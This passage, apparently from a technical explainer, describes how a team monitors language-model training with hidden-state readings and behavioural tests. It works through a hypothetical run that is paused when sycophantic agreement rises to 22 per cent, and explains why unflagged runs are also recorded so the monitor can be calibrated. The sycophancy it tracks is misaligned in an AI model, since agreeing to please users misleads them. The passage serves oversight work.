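Suppose the highest score among the 19 runs was 5.4, and the SFT model agreed sycophantically on 14 per cent of prompts. At step 150, the new run scores 6.1, and it scores 5.9 on new prompts, where the limit is 5.5. This is level 2, so the team runs the behavioural tests. Sycophantic agreement is 16 per cent, within the limit of 19, and the other behaviours are also acceptable. Training continues, and the team records the alarm as false so far. At step 600, the hidden-state readings are back in their ordinary range, but a scheduled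 test shows sycophantic agreement at 22 per cent, which is over the limit, so the team pauses the run.

After each run, the team records the readings and the final behavioural results, even if the monitor raised no alarm. If it tested only the flagged runs, it would never find the bad runs the monitor missed and could not calculate a hit rate. Once it has enough good and bad runs, it can replace the noise-floor limit with one calibrated on outcomes and test that limit on later runs. It would make sense to let a hidden-state reading pause training by itself only after that test.
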